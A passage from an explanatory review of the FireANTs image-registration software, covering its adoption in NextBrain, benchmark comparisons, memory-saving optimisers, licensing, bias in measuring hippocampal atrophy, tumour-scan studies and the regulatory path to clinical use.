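With one feature and one displacement, the cost might be C = (φ − F)² + φ², where the second term discourages large displacements. The minimum is at φ\* = F/2. Here H is 4 and B is −2, so dφ\* = 0.5 dF. If increasing the displacement by 0.1 would make the labels overlap better, the network should raise the feature by 0.2. In a real registration, H is far too large to invert, so a program has to approximate the effect of the inverse.

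The calculation doesn't depend on how the solver reached the minimum, so in principle any solver that gets close to it will work. Users can also change the type of warp or the regularization without retraining the network. The learned features vary even where brightness is nearly uniform, which gives the solver a useful slope where the raw images provide little.

On OASIS, this system's Dice overlap of 0.862 was close to the 0.855 TransMorph scored when trained with labels and below LKU-Net's 0.904, although these scores come from separate evaluations. So on familiar scans, adding a solver doesn't beat the best network trained with labels. The Penn group argues that combining a network with a solver handles changes in voxel shape, image size and preparation better, even compared with networks trained on synthetic images. This is plausible because the solver works on any grid. But the features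 still come from a trained network, and if a new contrast distorts them, the solver will align the distorted features.

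## Use by other laboratories and later versions of the software

NextBrain, a brain-labelling tool, uses FireANTs for one step. Its developers built its atlas, which has 333 regions in each hemisphere, from microscope slices of five donated brains. *Fast segmentation with the NextBrain histological atlas* (Puonti, Nolan and colleagues, 2026) describes the version that uses FireANTs. That version is now the only one in FreeSurfer, a widely used package of brain-analysis tools. The developers dropped the original version and one based on SynthMorph to simplify the code, and they consider the FireANTs version more versatile than the SynthMorph one (Iglesias, *Bayesian Segmentation with Histological Atlas "NextBrain"*).

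To label a scan, NextBrain has to fit its atlas to it. The original program alternated between estimating how bright each tissue is in the scan and deforming the atlas to match. Every new brightness estimate changed the cost function for the registration, so the program had to go back and forth many times. The new version goes through the steps once:

1. BrainFM, a trained network, outlines the main structures at a resolution of 1 millimetre.
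2. The program measures the typical brightness inside these outlines and uses it to turn the atlas into a synthetic scan with the same contrast as the real one.
3. The one-directional version of FireANTs deforms the synthetic scan to match the real one.
4. The program estimates the brightness of 16 tissue types again and assigns a region to every voxel.

In the third step, the loss function combines local cross-correlation with the Dice overlap between BrainFM's outlines and those of the atlas. FireANTs therefore relies partly on a trained network here, as it did in Penn's test on rats and mice.

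### How much of NextBrain's speed comes from FireANTs

Puonti and colleagues give times for both versions on both kinds of processor:

| | Original | New version | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary processor | over 48 h | 22 min | about 130 |
| Graphics processor | about 60 min | 4.7 min | about 13 |

The original program was already about 48 times as fast on a graphics processor. The redesign therefore accounts for a factor of 13 in the total speed-up of roughly 600, and FireANTs is only one part of the redesign. The new version also drops the repeated alternation, assigns labels at 0.4 millimetres instead of 0.3, and keeps only 264 of the regions.

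It also registers the atlas at the resolution of the scan. An ordinary 1-millimetre scan has about 37 times fewer voxels than one at 0.3 millimetres, which would make any registration program faster. The published times don't separate these changes, so FireANTs may account for all of the 13-fold speedup or only part of it. The redesign matters far more on an ordinary processor, which still produces a result in under half an hour.

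According to Puonti and colleagues, registration still accounts for most of the computation. If so, FireANTs presumably takes minutes in this setting, whereas Penn measured one or two seconds for a pair of brain scans.

*Adaptive Riemannian Optimization for Multi-Scale Diffeomorphic Matching* reports that processing time for brains outside the body fell from a week to less than five minutes, but the two times seem to be for different kinds of image. The week was for the Visible Human, a set of photographs of a donor's head, sliced every 0.15 millimetres. The new version labelled it in about 90 minutes on the same eight-core workstation, and averaged 4.7 minutes over 20 ordinary scans of living people.

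### Whether NextBrain lost accuracy

The Penn article also says that using FireANTs led to "no loss in performance as measured by Dice overlap". Only one brain had hand-drawn labels for this comparison, and they covered 98 regions in one hemisphere. The average Dice overlap was 0.610 with the new version and 0.626 with the original. Puonti and colleagues call this comparable, which is fair because the difference of 0.016 is small relative to the standard deviation of about 0.2 across regions. It is still a loss, though, and one hemisphere is too little data to tell whether it would occur in other brains.

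They also expect some loss in convoluted parts of the brain. Where the atlas does not clearly assign a voxel to one of two tissues, the synthetic scan gives it an average brightness that may match neither.

The other tests are larger but less direct. On 3,227 scans of healthy people, the main structures overlapped with the labels from another program by 0.83 to 0.93. In 185 cases where people had repeat scans, the volumes of most regions agreed well, with an intraclass correlation above 0.8, where 1 means perfect agreement. All the regions below 0.8 were smaller than 30 cubic millimetres. But on 1-millimetre scans, NextBrain takes many internal boundaries largely from the atlas, so it could put a boundary in the same wrong place on both scans.

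NextBrain's developers based the two blur widths for FireANTs on Penn's paper and checked them by eye on their own scans. They then used the same settings for MRI, X-ray images and photographs, which supports Penn's claim that FireANTs needs little tuning. However, the settings allow very large deformations, and Iglesias suggests doubling both widths for people without severe brain shrinkage.

In *Run NextBrain on a high-res 3D dataset* (2025), a thread on the FreeSurfer mailing list, a user reported that the fast version of NextBrain failed on a graphics processor with a brain scan at a resolution of about 0.3 millimetres. It processed that scan on an ordinary processor, but the system stopped it partway through a scan at 0.15 millimetres. The user was advised to use an ordinary processor with a lot of memory. FireANTs was probably not the cause, because estimating brightness takes most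 of the memory, and the fast version may have used SynthMorph instead at the time.

### Comparisons by other groups

*Is Deformable Image Registration Ready for Brain Metastasis Reirradiation Dose Accumulation?* (2026) compares registration methods on 87 cases from patients whose brain tumours had come back. SINR and the symmetric version of FireANTs, which both optimise each pair of scans separately, were the most accurate. uniGradICON did worse than networks trained specifically on healthy brains.

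| Method | Time | Graphics memory |
|---|---|---|
| FireANTs, one-directional | 13 s | 2.6 GB |
| FireANTs, symmetric | 20 s | 4.2 GB |
| SINR | 159 s | 3.7 GB |
| ANTs (SyN), ordinary processor | 316 s | – |
| Greedy, ordinary processor | 344 s | – |

Symmetric FireANTs was 16 times as fast as ANTs here, taking 20 seconds instead of about five minutes. That is a big improvement for users, but far less than the speedups of hundreds of times that Penn reports. ANTs took about as long as in Penn's table for IBSR18, so most of the discrepancy comes from FireANTs, which took only two seconds in that table. Larger images or more rounds could explain the longer time here.

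*PolyPose* (2025) aligns a three-dimensional scan with a few flat X-rays taken during a procedure. X-rays don't record depth, so a few can't determine millions of separate displacements. PolyPose therefore assumes that bones don't bend. It finds a rotation and a shift for each bone and blends these motions in the tissue between them. Describing the motion of twenty bones takes only 120 numbers. PolyPose tests a candidate alignment by simulating the X-rays that the deformed scan would produce and comparing them with the real ones.

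Penn cites the PolyPose paper as an independent evaluation in which FireANTs was a strong baseline and beat several methods designed for X-rays. The paper reports that PolyPose did better than existing methods, both trained networks and solvers. This is to be expected, because PolyPose is given information that the X-rays lack about which parts are rigid. FireANTs doesn't use this information unless a user builds it in.

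FireANTs also trails some methods on Wizwand, a website that collects results from papers. In its table *Brain MRI Registration on Mindboggle*, with results from December 2025, FireANTs had a Dice overlap of 0.597 for regions of the cortex, compared with 0.703 for NeurAlign and 0.618 for uniGradICON. SynthMorph scored lower than FireANTs on the cortex (0.577) but higher on deeper structures (0.806 against 0.790).

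The table also has a column headed "Fold Success Rate", where FireANTs has 160.4 and SynthMorph has 0. A rate can't exceed 100 per cent, so the column probably counts folds. If so, FireANTs produced some folds, contrary to Penn's results. A second-hand table with a faulty heading is weak evidence, but it is consistent with LUMIR, where the best networks also had a higher Dice overlap than FireANTs on healthy brains.

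### Larger images and fused operations

The rewritten operations and the method for splitting an image among graphics processors come from the Penn group's GigaVoxel project, which appeared at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. On OASIS scans, Jena and colleagues compared the standard and the fused form of the two main mismatch measures:

| Measure | Code | Time | Memory | Dice overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
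| Cross-correlation | Standard FireANTs | 1.44 s | 1,045 MB | 0.788 |
| Cross-correlation | Fused | 0.50 s | 578 MB | 0.787 |
| Mutual information | Standard PyTorch | 7.51 s | 12,206 MB | 0.759 |
| Mutual information | PyTorch's compiler | 1.05 s | 3,866 MB | 0.759 |
| Mutual information | Fused | 2.90 s | 578 MB | 0.759 |

Fusing made both measures faster without reducing accuracy. But for mutual information, PyTorch's own compiler, which fuses operations automatically, was almost three times as fast as Penn's hand-written code, so the hand-written code is the better choice there only when memory is short. The Penn group also used fused cross-correlation to train TransMorph, a competing network, in 28 hours instead of 171.

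To test whether high resolution improves accuracy, the group generated simulated brain scans with voxels 0.25 millimetres wide. The networks ran out of memory on the finer images, so had to process them in patches (marked here with an asterisk). The original FireANTs code also needed patches at 0.25 millimetres.

| Method | Dice at 1 mm | Dice at 0.5 mm | Dice at 0.25 mm |
|---|---|---|---|
| FireANTs, fused | 0.838 | 0.872 | 0.895 |
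| FireANTs, original code | 0.822 | 0.841 | 0.777\* |
| CLAIRE | 0.776 | 0.779 | 0.809 |
| VFA | 0.851 | 0.805\* | 0.714\* |
| TransMorph | 0.851 | 0.759\* | 0.689\* |

At 1 millimetre, the two networks beat FireANTs. Both had trained with labels on OASIS, the dataset that the simulated scans imitate. At finer resolutions, FireANTs improved and the networks got worse. Much of their decline probably comes from the use of patches, since the original FireANTs code also lost accuracy when it had to use them. A small patch contains too little anatomy to show where it belongs.

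The group writes that it improved Dice overlap by 18.1 points at 0.25 millimetres, which is the difference from VFA. CLAIRE, the second-best method, was only 8.6 points behind. The group also claims a 62.1 per cent reduction in the distance between boundaries, this time compared with CLAIRE, whose distance was 0.570 millimetres. CLAIRE has exactly the same distance and standard deviation at 0.5 millimetres, so one of the two entries may be a copying error.

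The fused version also did better than the original code at 1 and 0.5 millimetres, where neither used patches. Fusing alone shouldn't cause this, and it didn't on OASIS, so the two versions probably ran with different settings. That makes it harder to tell how much of the gain is due to resolution. Real scans at 0.25 millimetres would probably also be noisier than simulated ones.

Jena and colleagues tested how memory use grows for images too large for one graphics processor. They gave each processor a block of 343 million voxels and found that the memory needed per processor stayed constant as they added more. In principle, a laboratory can therefore register an image of any size if it has enough processors. When the group left out the exchange of borders between neighbouring blocks, the deformed images had visible errors and the labels overlapped less.

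### Replacing Adam to save memory

In March 2026, Jena and colleagues proposed an optimiser for FireANTs that stores a single number in place of the two running averages kept by the Adam optimiser. For a warp of one billion voxels, at four bytes per number, those averages take 24 gigabytes of memory, in addition to 12 gigabytes for the warp itself.

It adapts the Levenberg–Marquardt method, which dates from the 1940s. The original method solves

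(JᵀJ + λI) Δθ = −Jᵀr,

where r is the list of errors to reduce, J contains their slopes with respect to the parameters θ, I is the identity matrix, and Δθ is the step. The damping λ sets how cautious the step is. With λ = 0 the method relies fully on its estimate of the curvature, and with a very large λ it takes short steps of ordinary gradient descent.

For a warp, JᵀJ would have far too many entries to store. The Penn group treats the loss for the whole image as a single error r and ignores all connections between voxels. That leaves a 3 × 3 matrix ggᵀ for each voxel, where g is the gradient there. A standard formula for the inverse then gives the step directly:

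Δu = −r g / (‖g‖² + λ).

Suppose r is 0.5 and λ is 0.01. A voxel whose gradient has length 1 gets a step of length 0.5. A gradient of length 0.1 gives a step of 2.5, and one of length 0.001 gives a step of 0.05. The formula enlarges the step where the signal is moderately weak and keeps it small where the gradient is near zero and probably noise. FireANTs then limits the step as usual to avoid folds and composes it with the current warp.

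The group calls this a second-order method, but the formula changes only the length of each arrow, not its direction. It can even out differences between voxels, as Adam does, but it can't correct for a loss that is steep across an edge and flat along it. The group also tried pooling the matrices of neighbouring voxels, which lets the direction change. On LUMIR brain scans, this lowered the Dice overlap from 0.872 to as low as 0.828, depending on the size of the neighbourhood.

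| Images | Pairs | Adam | Levenberg–Marquardt |
|---|---|---|---|
| LUMIR brains, Dice overlap | 38 | 0.865 | 0.872 |
| OASIS brains, Dice overlap | 19 | 0.803 | 0.829 |
| Abdomen, MRI to CT, Dice overlap | 48 | 0.761 | 0.762 |
| NLST lungs, landmark error | 10 | 0.85 mm | 1.68 mm |

The brain results favour the new optimiser, but the group chose the optimiser's settings in 50 trials on the same LUMIR pairs and reports no such search for Adam. The OASIS gain of 0.026 is also uncertain, because a table of variants elsewhere in the paper gives the new optimiser an OASIS score of 0.8028 with a standard deviation of 0.0333, exactly the figures for Adam. Either the table entry or the gain is a mistake.

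On the lungs, a single failed pair accounts for most of the difference. Without it, the error was 0.95 millimetres, still higher than Adam's 0.83. The group suggests that Adam's use of past gradients makes it more robust on noisy or heavily deformed images. An optional safeguard, off by default in FireANTs, undoes any step that makes the loss much worse. It reduced the error of the failed pair from 8.16 to 2.75 millimetres but slightly worsened the other nine.

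The damping is the part most likely to go wrong. The software multiplies the damping parameter λ by 1.5 after each step that increases the loss and by 0.975 after each successful step, so it takes 16 successful steps to reverse one increase in λ. If the first factor is 3 instead of 1.5, it takes 43, and λ can grow until the warp hardly changes. On LUMIR, the Dice overlap stayed above 0.870 with factors up to 2.27 but dropped to about 0.736 with factors above 3.8, little better than with no deformable alignment.

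The documentation doesn't make this danger clear. FireANTs' *Greedy Registration with Levenberg-Marquardt* lists 1.5 to 10 as a reasonable range for the factor and uses 5 in an example. The example may work because it also lowers λ faster after good steps, by a factor of 0.7, and so needs only five of them to recover. Someone who changes only the first factor to 5 should expect a bad result.

The memory saving is easier to confirm. On a cube of 512 voxels a side, peak memory fell from 12,296 to 9,272 megabytes, a saving close to the 24 bytes per voxel that Adam's averages should take. At the same rate, an image of a billion voxels would need about 96 gigabytes with Adam and 72 without it, so a single 80-gigabyte graphics processor could handle it without Adam. On cubes up to 320 voxels a side, the new optimiser saved only about 11 per cent of the total, so people who register ordinary brain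 scans have little reason to switch to save memory. On large volumes, the gain in speed is only about four per cent.

### Installing and running FireANTs

Jena and colleagues recommend installing FireANTs with Docker, which supplies the program and everything it depends on. Users can also download the code from GitHub or install the package with a single command from PyPI, the public collection of Python software. The PyPI package doesn't include the fused operations, which users have to compile themselves.

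Some of the published examples depend on the fused code. The sample script for the new optimiser, for instance, selects fused cross-correlation, so it presumably won't run after the one-line installation. Users can select ordinary cross-correlation instead, but it is slower and needs more memory.

A basic registration takes about a dozen lines of Python. The user loads the two images, lists the shrinking factors and the number of rounds at each, chooses a mismatch measure and an optimiser, and starts the run. People who don't program can use the command-line tools, and a separate script builds templates from a configuration file. Jena and colleagues also designed the software to accept two images of different sizes.

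PyPI listed version 1.5.0 in May 2026. By November, Zhao and colleagues were using version 1.5.1, with version 1.2.0 of the fused operations. For OASIS, they used Penn's released script instead of the package's default settings. Because those defaults may not match the settings in the papers, using the released script and noting the version would help anyone trying to reproduce a published result.

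On the PyPI page, Jena and colleagues claim only "up to 10x speedup" over traditional methods and trained networks, whereas in their article they claim a speedup of a hundredfold or more over ANTs.

### The licence

Penn calls FireANTs open source. By the usual definition, the code must be published, and anyone must be free to use the software for any purpose, including a commercial one, and to change it and distribute the result.

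ANTs meets this definition. Ecosyste.ms' *Advanced Normalization Tools (ANTs)* lists its licence as Apache 2.0, which lets companies build the code into products they sell if they keep the copyright notices and mark their changes. The ANTs manual also states that industry can use the software freely.

FireANTs may not come with the same rights as ANTs. Its developers refer users to a licence file, "especially pertaining to redistribution of code and derivative works". Software must allow both to count as open source, and the developers would have little reason to single them out if the licence were fully permissive. A laboratory that only runs FireANTs on its own scans is unlikely to be affected, but a company that wants to ship a modified version should have the licence checked first, even if it already ships modified versions of ANTs.

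## What is known about use in the clinic

Gee expects FireANTs to help in hospitals mainly with follow-up scans. He told Penn Engineering that "a large fraction of radiology reads" involve comparing a patient's new scan with an older one. Registration could highlight the differences automatically, he said, but a program that takes too long doesn't fit the clinical workflow.

Gee gives no figure for that fraction. Lakhani and colleagues searched 1.8 million radiology reports and found that about 39 per cent mentioned a comparison with an earlier examination. The true share is probably higher, because radiologists often look at old scans without saying so in the report.

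In 2015, *Accelerating Neuroimage Registration through Parallel Computation of Similarity Metric* described ANTs as too slow for clinical use and moved part of the calculation to a graphics processor. For an ordinary follow-up, though, the result only has to be ready when the radiologist opens the scan, so the five minutes or so that ANTs needed in the San Francisco tumour study would often be fast enough. Speed matters more to a hospital that wants to process every scan. With 100 brain scans a day, ANTs would occupy one machine for almost nine hours at 316 seconds per scan. Symmetric FireANTs, at 20 seconds per scan, would finish in 33 minutes.

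*Advancing radiology with registration based change tracking*, a trade article about a 2024 review, describes a different obstacle, which is that existing models may not work across varied patients and diseases. FireANTs has an advantage here in principle because it has no training data for new patients to differ from.

### Where hospitals already use registration

Many commercial systems for planning radiotherapy include deformable registration, according to Nenoff (2023). Clinicians use it to carry the outlines of organs from an old scan to a new one, and to add up the radiation that the same tissue received in different sessions. The errors can be large and hard to measure, and specialists have not agreed on what counts as a good result. A faster program would let a clinic repeat a registration with several settings and see how much the answer changes, though it wouldn't resolve these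 problems.

Speed matters more in surgery. The brain shifts once surgeons open the skull and remove tissue, so the MRI from before the operation no longer matches the patient. *The Brain Resection Multimodal Image Registration (ReMIND2Reg) 2025 Challenge* (2025) describes a competition in which teams match such an MRI to ultrasound images taken after the removal. The organisers want methods fast enough to run during the operation.

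Accuracy is the bigger problem there. *What neurosurgeons need to see* (2026) cites an average landmark error in that challenge of about 4.81 millimetres before registration and 4.42 millimetres for the best entry. Human observers marking the same landmarks differed by about 1.89 millimetres. The best program removed only 8 per cent of the error, so getting the same result in two seconds would hardly help the surgeon. Other groups work with X-rays instead. *New AI technique could make minimally invasive surgeries safer and more precise* (Zewe, 2026) describes an MIT system that rapidly matches X-rays taken during an operation to an earlier three-dimensional scan.

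### From a warp to a rate of shrinkage

If the first scan is the fixed image and the Jacobian determinant averages 0.985 over a patient's hippocampus, the hippocampus has lost 1.5 per cent of its volume. One that started at 1,455 cubic millimetres would have lost about 22 cubic millimetres. The annual rate of loss is 1.5 per cent if the scans were taken a year apart, or 3 per cent if they were taken six months apart.

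A program can also measure the loss without calculating the Jacobian. Yushkevich, Avants and colleagues (2010), in *Bias in estimation of hippocampal atrophy using deformation-based morphometry*, filled the hippocampus in the first scan with a mesh of small tetrahedra and moved the corners with the warp. They then compared the total volumes:

A = (V₁ − V₂) / V₁,

where V₁ is the volume in the first scan, V₂ the volume in the second, and A the share lost. This avoids estimating slopes from neighbouring voxels, which causes errors where the warp isn't very smooth. ALOHA, the program that *Regional deep atrophy* uses to measure hippocampal loss, also works with a mesh.

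If a structure shrinks evenly by 1.5 per cent in volume, each of its dimensions shrinks by 0.5 per cent. A part of the hippocampus 10 millimetres wide then becomes 0.05 millimetres narrower, a twentieth of the width of a typical voxel. Penn's accuracy tests on brains mostly align different people, whose anatomy differs by far more than that, so they are weak evidence of whether FireANTs can measure a change this small.

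Yushkevich and colleagues, who work in Gee's laboratory, used ANTs on scans from a large American study of Alzheimer's disease. They found that the hippocampus shrank over a year by an average of 0.69 per cent in 57 healthy older people and 2.04 per cent in 80 patients with mild cognitive impairment, which often precedes dementia. In a 2009 meta-analysis, Barnes and colleagues estimated the yearly loss at about 1.4 per cent in healthy people and 4.7 per cent in people with Alzheimer's disease. A patient whose hippocampus shrank by 1.5 per cent in a year could therefore be ageing normally or in the early stages of a disease.

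Measurement error makes it harder to tell. In the American study, each visit produced two scans of the same kind, one shortly after the other. Yushkevich and colleagues randomly labelled one as the first scan and the other as the follow-up, then measured the change between them, which should have been zero. With their most balanced set-up, the average measured change was 0.08 per cent, but the standard deviation was 0.99 percentage points. If the errors follow a normal distribution, about one person in 13 would appear to have lost at least 1.5 per cent of the hippocampus within the same visit. The error is probably larger for scans taken a year apart, because the scanner drifts and the patient lies in a different position.

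People also differ in how fast they lose tissue. The one-year figures had a standard deviation of 1.10 points among the healthy people and 1.91 among the patients. If both groups were normally distributed, a cut-off halfway between their averages would misclassify about 27 per cent of the healthy people and 36 per cent of the patients. A longer interval helps, because the real loss accumulates while the measurement error stays roughly the same.

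A small spread in results isn't enough to make a program useful, because a program that reported the same loss for everyone would have no spread but would be useless for distinguishing fast tissue loss from slow. *Non-linear registration improves statistical power to detect hippocampal atrophy* compares ANTs with three other programs on people with mild cognitive impairment. In the small group of scans used to tune the programs, all four measured a loss of about 5 per cent over two years. ANTs had the smallest spread, but it also measured the smallest difference between people who were losing tissue quickly and those losing it slowly.

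No comparable figures for FireANTs appear to exist. The closest are NextBrain's volumes from repeat scans, but NextBrain labels each scan separately and doesn't warp one onto the other. The missing test, running FireANTs in both orders on same-visit scans of all 137 people, would take less than ten minutes at two seconds per registration.

### When one scan is the reference

Yushkevich and colleagues also used the same-visit scans to test what happens when a program leaves one scan untouched and applies every transformation to the other. The false change was larger than the yearly loss they were trying to measure:

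| Scan that the program transforms | False loss within one visit | One-year loss, healthy people | One-year loss, mild cognitive impairment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second scan only | 3.12% | 4.42% | 5.80% |
| Both, each halfway | 0.08% | 0.69% | 2.04% |
| First scan only | −3.30% | −1.88% | −0.07% |

With the first set-up, healthy people seem to lose tissue almost as fast as patients with Alzheimer's disease. With the last set-up, patients whose hippocampus is shrinking seem stable, and healthy people seem to gain tissue.

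Researchers can partly get around this bias by comparing patients with healthy people. The difference between the two groups was 1.38 points when the program transformed only the second scan and 1.35 points when it transformed both, so the bias nearly cancelled out. A doctor assessing a single patient has no control group, so the bias is more serious in a clinic than in a study.

Most of it came from the rigid stage. Rotating a scan blurs it slightly. If the program rotates only the second scan, it then compares a blurred image with a sharp one, and the deformable stage makes up for part of the difference by moving the edges. The remedy is to split the rigid transformation in two. If the whole transformation is T(x) = Qx + b, with Q the rotation and b the shift, then half of it is

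T^½(x) = Q^½ x + (I + Q^½)⁻¹ b,

where I is the identity matrix and Q^½ is half the rotation. Applying T^½ twice gives T. If the patient's head has turned by 4 degrees, the program turns each scan by 2 degrees towards the other, and both lose about the same amount of sharpness.

Once the group had split the rigid stage evenly, making the deformable stage symmetric mattered little. A one-directional deformable stage gave a false change of 0.03 or 0.25 per cent, depending on which scan it deformed. Choosing the symmetric version of FireANTs is therefore not enough to prevent the bias. The example command in FireANTs' documentation runs a rigid and an affine stage before the symmetric one, so anyone measuring shrinkage this way should check that both scans are interpolated equally. Resampling after each stage raised the false loss from 3.12 to 5.15 per cent in the Penn experiment, but FireANTs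 avoids this increase by resampling the image only once.

The group found a similar bias with another registration program. The bias is sometimes smaller, however. *Longitudinal Assessment of Global and Regional Rate of Grey Matter Atrophy* studied 1,172 healthy older adults, aligning each follow-up scan to the first one, and acknowledges that this method generally overestimates grey matter loss. But its estimate was only 10 per cent higher than the one from comparing people of different ages at the start of the study.

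*Methodological considerations in longitudinal morphometry of traumatic brain injury* recommends methods that treat both scans alike. One such method averages the patient's own scans into a template and registers each scan to it. *Longitudinal deformation based morphometry pipeline to study neuroanatomical differences in structural MRI* does this with ANTs and reports fewer false positives in tests that included artificial volume changes. FireANTs can also build templates, and is fast enough to make one for every patient.

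A good check is to swap the scans and run the program again. The method in *Symmetric Diffeomorphic Modeling of Longitudinal Structural MRI* gave exactly consistent results in both orders, while symmetric FireANTs was off by 0.6 millimetres on average in LUMIR. The LUMIR test aligned scans of different people to an atlas, and two scans of one patient should agree much better. However, a loss of 1.5 per cent corresponds to movements of a few hundredths of a millimetre.

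### Tissue that has no counterpart

A diffeomorphism matches every point in one scan to a point in the other, even where no true counterpart exists, such as in a tumour that appeared after the first scan or tissue that a surgeon removed before the second.

When FireANTs aligns a new scan to an older one, it may shrink a tumour that has appeared since the older scan. It adds up the mismatch over the voxels of the fixed image, in this case the older scan, so the total mismatch is lower if the tumour covers fewer of them. For example, a tumour that fills a cube 10 millimetres wide would normally cover a thousand one-millimetre voxels, but the total would be lower if the warp squeezed it into one. That voxel would have a Jacobian determinant of 1,000. The warp would have no folds and would be valid, but it would imply that a speck of healthy tissue had grown a thousandfold. Worse, the tumour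 would almost vanish from the aligned image, where a radiologist might be looking for it. The smoothing in FireANTs should prevent anything so extreme, but not a milder version of it. It is safer to look for new tumours on the new scan after a rigid alignment only.

*Deep-Learning Atlas Registration for Melanoma Brain Metastases* (2026) describes this collapse when a network aligns patients' scans to an atlas. The paper's method prevents it by measuring the mismatch on the patient's own scan, where no tumour voxels are lost. A FireANTs user could get a similar effect by making the newer scan the fixed image. The program would then have to fill the tumour with stretched tissue from the older scan, and the user would again be treating one scan as the reference.

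*Spatial normalization for voxel-based lesion symptom mapping* tests two other remedies with ANTs. One leaves the damaged area out of the mismatch, so only the surrounding tissue and the smoothing determine the warp there. The other fills the damaged area with brightness values from the same place in the opposite half of the brain, which works only if that half is healthy. Both need an outline of the damage before registration starts. FireANTs accepts custom mismatch measures, so a programmer could add the first remedy.

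Surgery can make scans harder to align even before the deformable stage. In *From Pre- to Intra-operative MRI* (2026), a study of epilepsy operations, the researchers found that the surgical cavity made standard tools hard to use directly. They marked landmarks by hand on the scans from the operating room to make the rigid alignment reliable. Placing landmarks by hand takes far longer than computing a warp with FireANTs.

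### Eighty-seven pairs of tumour scans

The published FireANTs paper, *Adaptive Riemannian Optimization for Multi-Scale Diffeomorphic Matching*, tests how well the software aligns images, but not whether it leads to better diagnoses or better outcomes for patients. By late 2026 there was also no sign of a clinical trial or of a reader study, in which radiologists interpret scans with and without the program.

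The closest thing to clinical evidence is *Is Deformable Image Registration Ready for Brain Metastasis Reirradiation Dose Accumulation?*, from the University of California, San Francisco. The patients' brain tumours had come back after focused radiation. Before treating the same place again, a doctor wants to know how much radiation the surrounding healthy tissue has already absorbed. Registration can map the old dose onto the new scan, but small alignment errors matter because the dose falls steeply at the edge of a tumour. If the dose drops by 3 gray (the unit of absorbed radiation) per millimetre, a 2-millimetre alignment error makes the total dose estimate wrong by 6 gray.

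Clinicians had drawn tumour outlines on both scans. The researchers warped the earlier outline and compared it with the later one.

| Method | Dice overlap | Boundary distance (mm) | Volume slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rigid alignment only | 0.417 | 4.62 | – |
| ANTs (SyN) | 0.624 | 3.15 | 0.552 |
| FireANTs, symmetric | 0.675 | 2.41 | 0.772 |
| FireANTs, symmetric, weighted | 0.681 | 2.38 | 0.805 |
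| SINR | 0.680 | 2.45 | 0.825 |

The boundary distance is the 95th percentile. The volume slope is a measure of how much of a tumour's growth or shrinkage the warp reproduces. Each doubling in volume counts as one step, and a slope of 1 is ideal. If the fitted line passes through zero, a slope of 0.772 means that a tumour that has doubled in volume appears to have grown by a factor of 1.7. With ANTs the factor would be 1.5. All the methods in the table understate the change in volume, which is what a doctor following a tumour most needs to know.

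The weighted version makes the mismatch near the tumour count for more. At a distance of d millimetres from the tumour, a voxel has the weight

w = 0.1 + 0.9 e^(−d/5),

so a voxel 5 millimetres away counts 0.43 times as much as one in the tumour. The weights come from the outline on the later scan, which the researchers also used for scoring, so this test is a little less independent than the others. A clinic would have that outline anyway, because it needs one to plan the treatment.

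FireANTs' lead over ANTs may be partly due to tuning. The researchers chose FireANTs' settings using some of the cases on which they compared the two, but for ANTs they used settings that had worked well on brain MRI in an earlier comparison by Jena and colleagues.

The researchers also left out the hardest cases. They kept 87 of the original 171 tumours, and 55 of the 97 patients. They excluded tumours that had developed a large cavity, tumours whose bright areas had no clear match in the other scan, and tumours with an unclear edge next to a blood vessel. The excluded tumours, almost half of the total, were largely cases of missing correspondence, and all of them would still need treatment decisions in a clinic.

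The researchers concluded that no method was accurate and consistent enough for "unmonitored use", even on the easier half. They recommend checking every case and plan to study how registration errors affect the calculated dose. The study did not measure doses or patient outcomes.

### From research code to a hospital product

FireANTs leaves most decisions to the user. The example command in its documentation uses mutual information for the rigid stage, cross-correlation for the affine stage and squared difference for the symmetric stage. Squared difference would be a poor choice for measuring shrinkage on MRI, because MRI brightness has no fixed unit. A researcher can try another metric, but a hospital needs a program that gives the same measurement whoever runs it.

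A company selling such a program would have to state exactly what the program is for, such as measuring yearly hippocampal loss in adults with suspected dementia. It would then fix the version and settings, test the program for that purpose on suitable patients, and make it reject scans it can't handle. After launch, the company would have to record failures and control every update.

US law treats software that analyses medical images for clinical use as a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) puts most image-processing software in its middle risk class. Manufacturers usually bring a new program to market by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. They must provide evidence that the program works as described, but generally do not have to prove that patients live longer or suffer less. Since February 2026, the FDA's quality-management rules for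 manufacturers have followed ISO 13485, the international standard for medical devices.

The European Union's 2017 Medical Device Regulation puts software that provides information for diagnosis or treatment decisions in class IIa or higher. An independent assessor, called a notified body, must therefore examine the manufacturer's quality system and technical documents. A European hospital may make software for its own patients under lighter rules if no equivalent product on the market meets their needs. That exception would be hard to use for software that measures brain volume, because products that do this are already on the market.

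NeuroQuant, which received FDA clearance in 2006, measures the volumes of brain structures on MRI and compares them with those of healthy people of the same age and sex. icobrain, from icometrix, is also cleared and reports brain volumes. A product built on FireANTs would have to compete with these on the reliability of its measurements, and a shorter running time might not matter to a radiologist who already gets the report before reading the scan.

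Penn Engineering's announcement mentions neither an application for regulatory clearance nor a hospital that uses FireANTs in patient care. A company could use FireANTs in a larger program, if the licence allows it. Any clearance would then cover the company's product, and the code on GitHub would remain research software.
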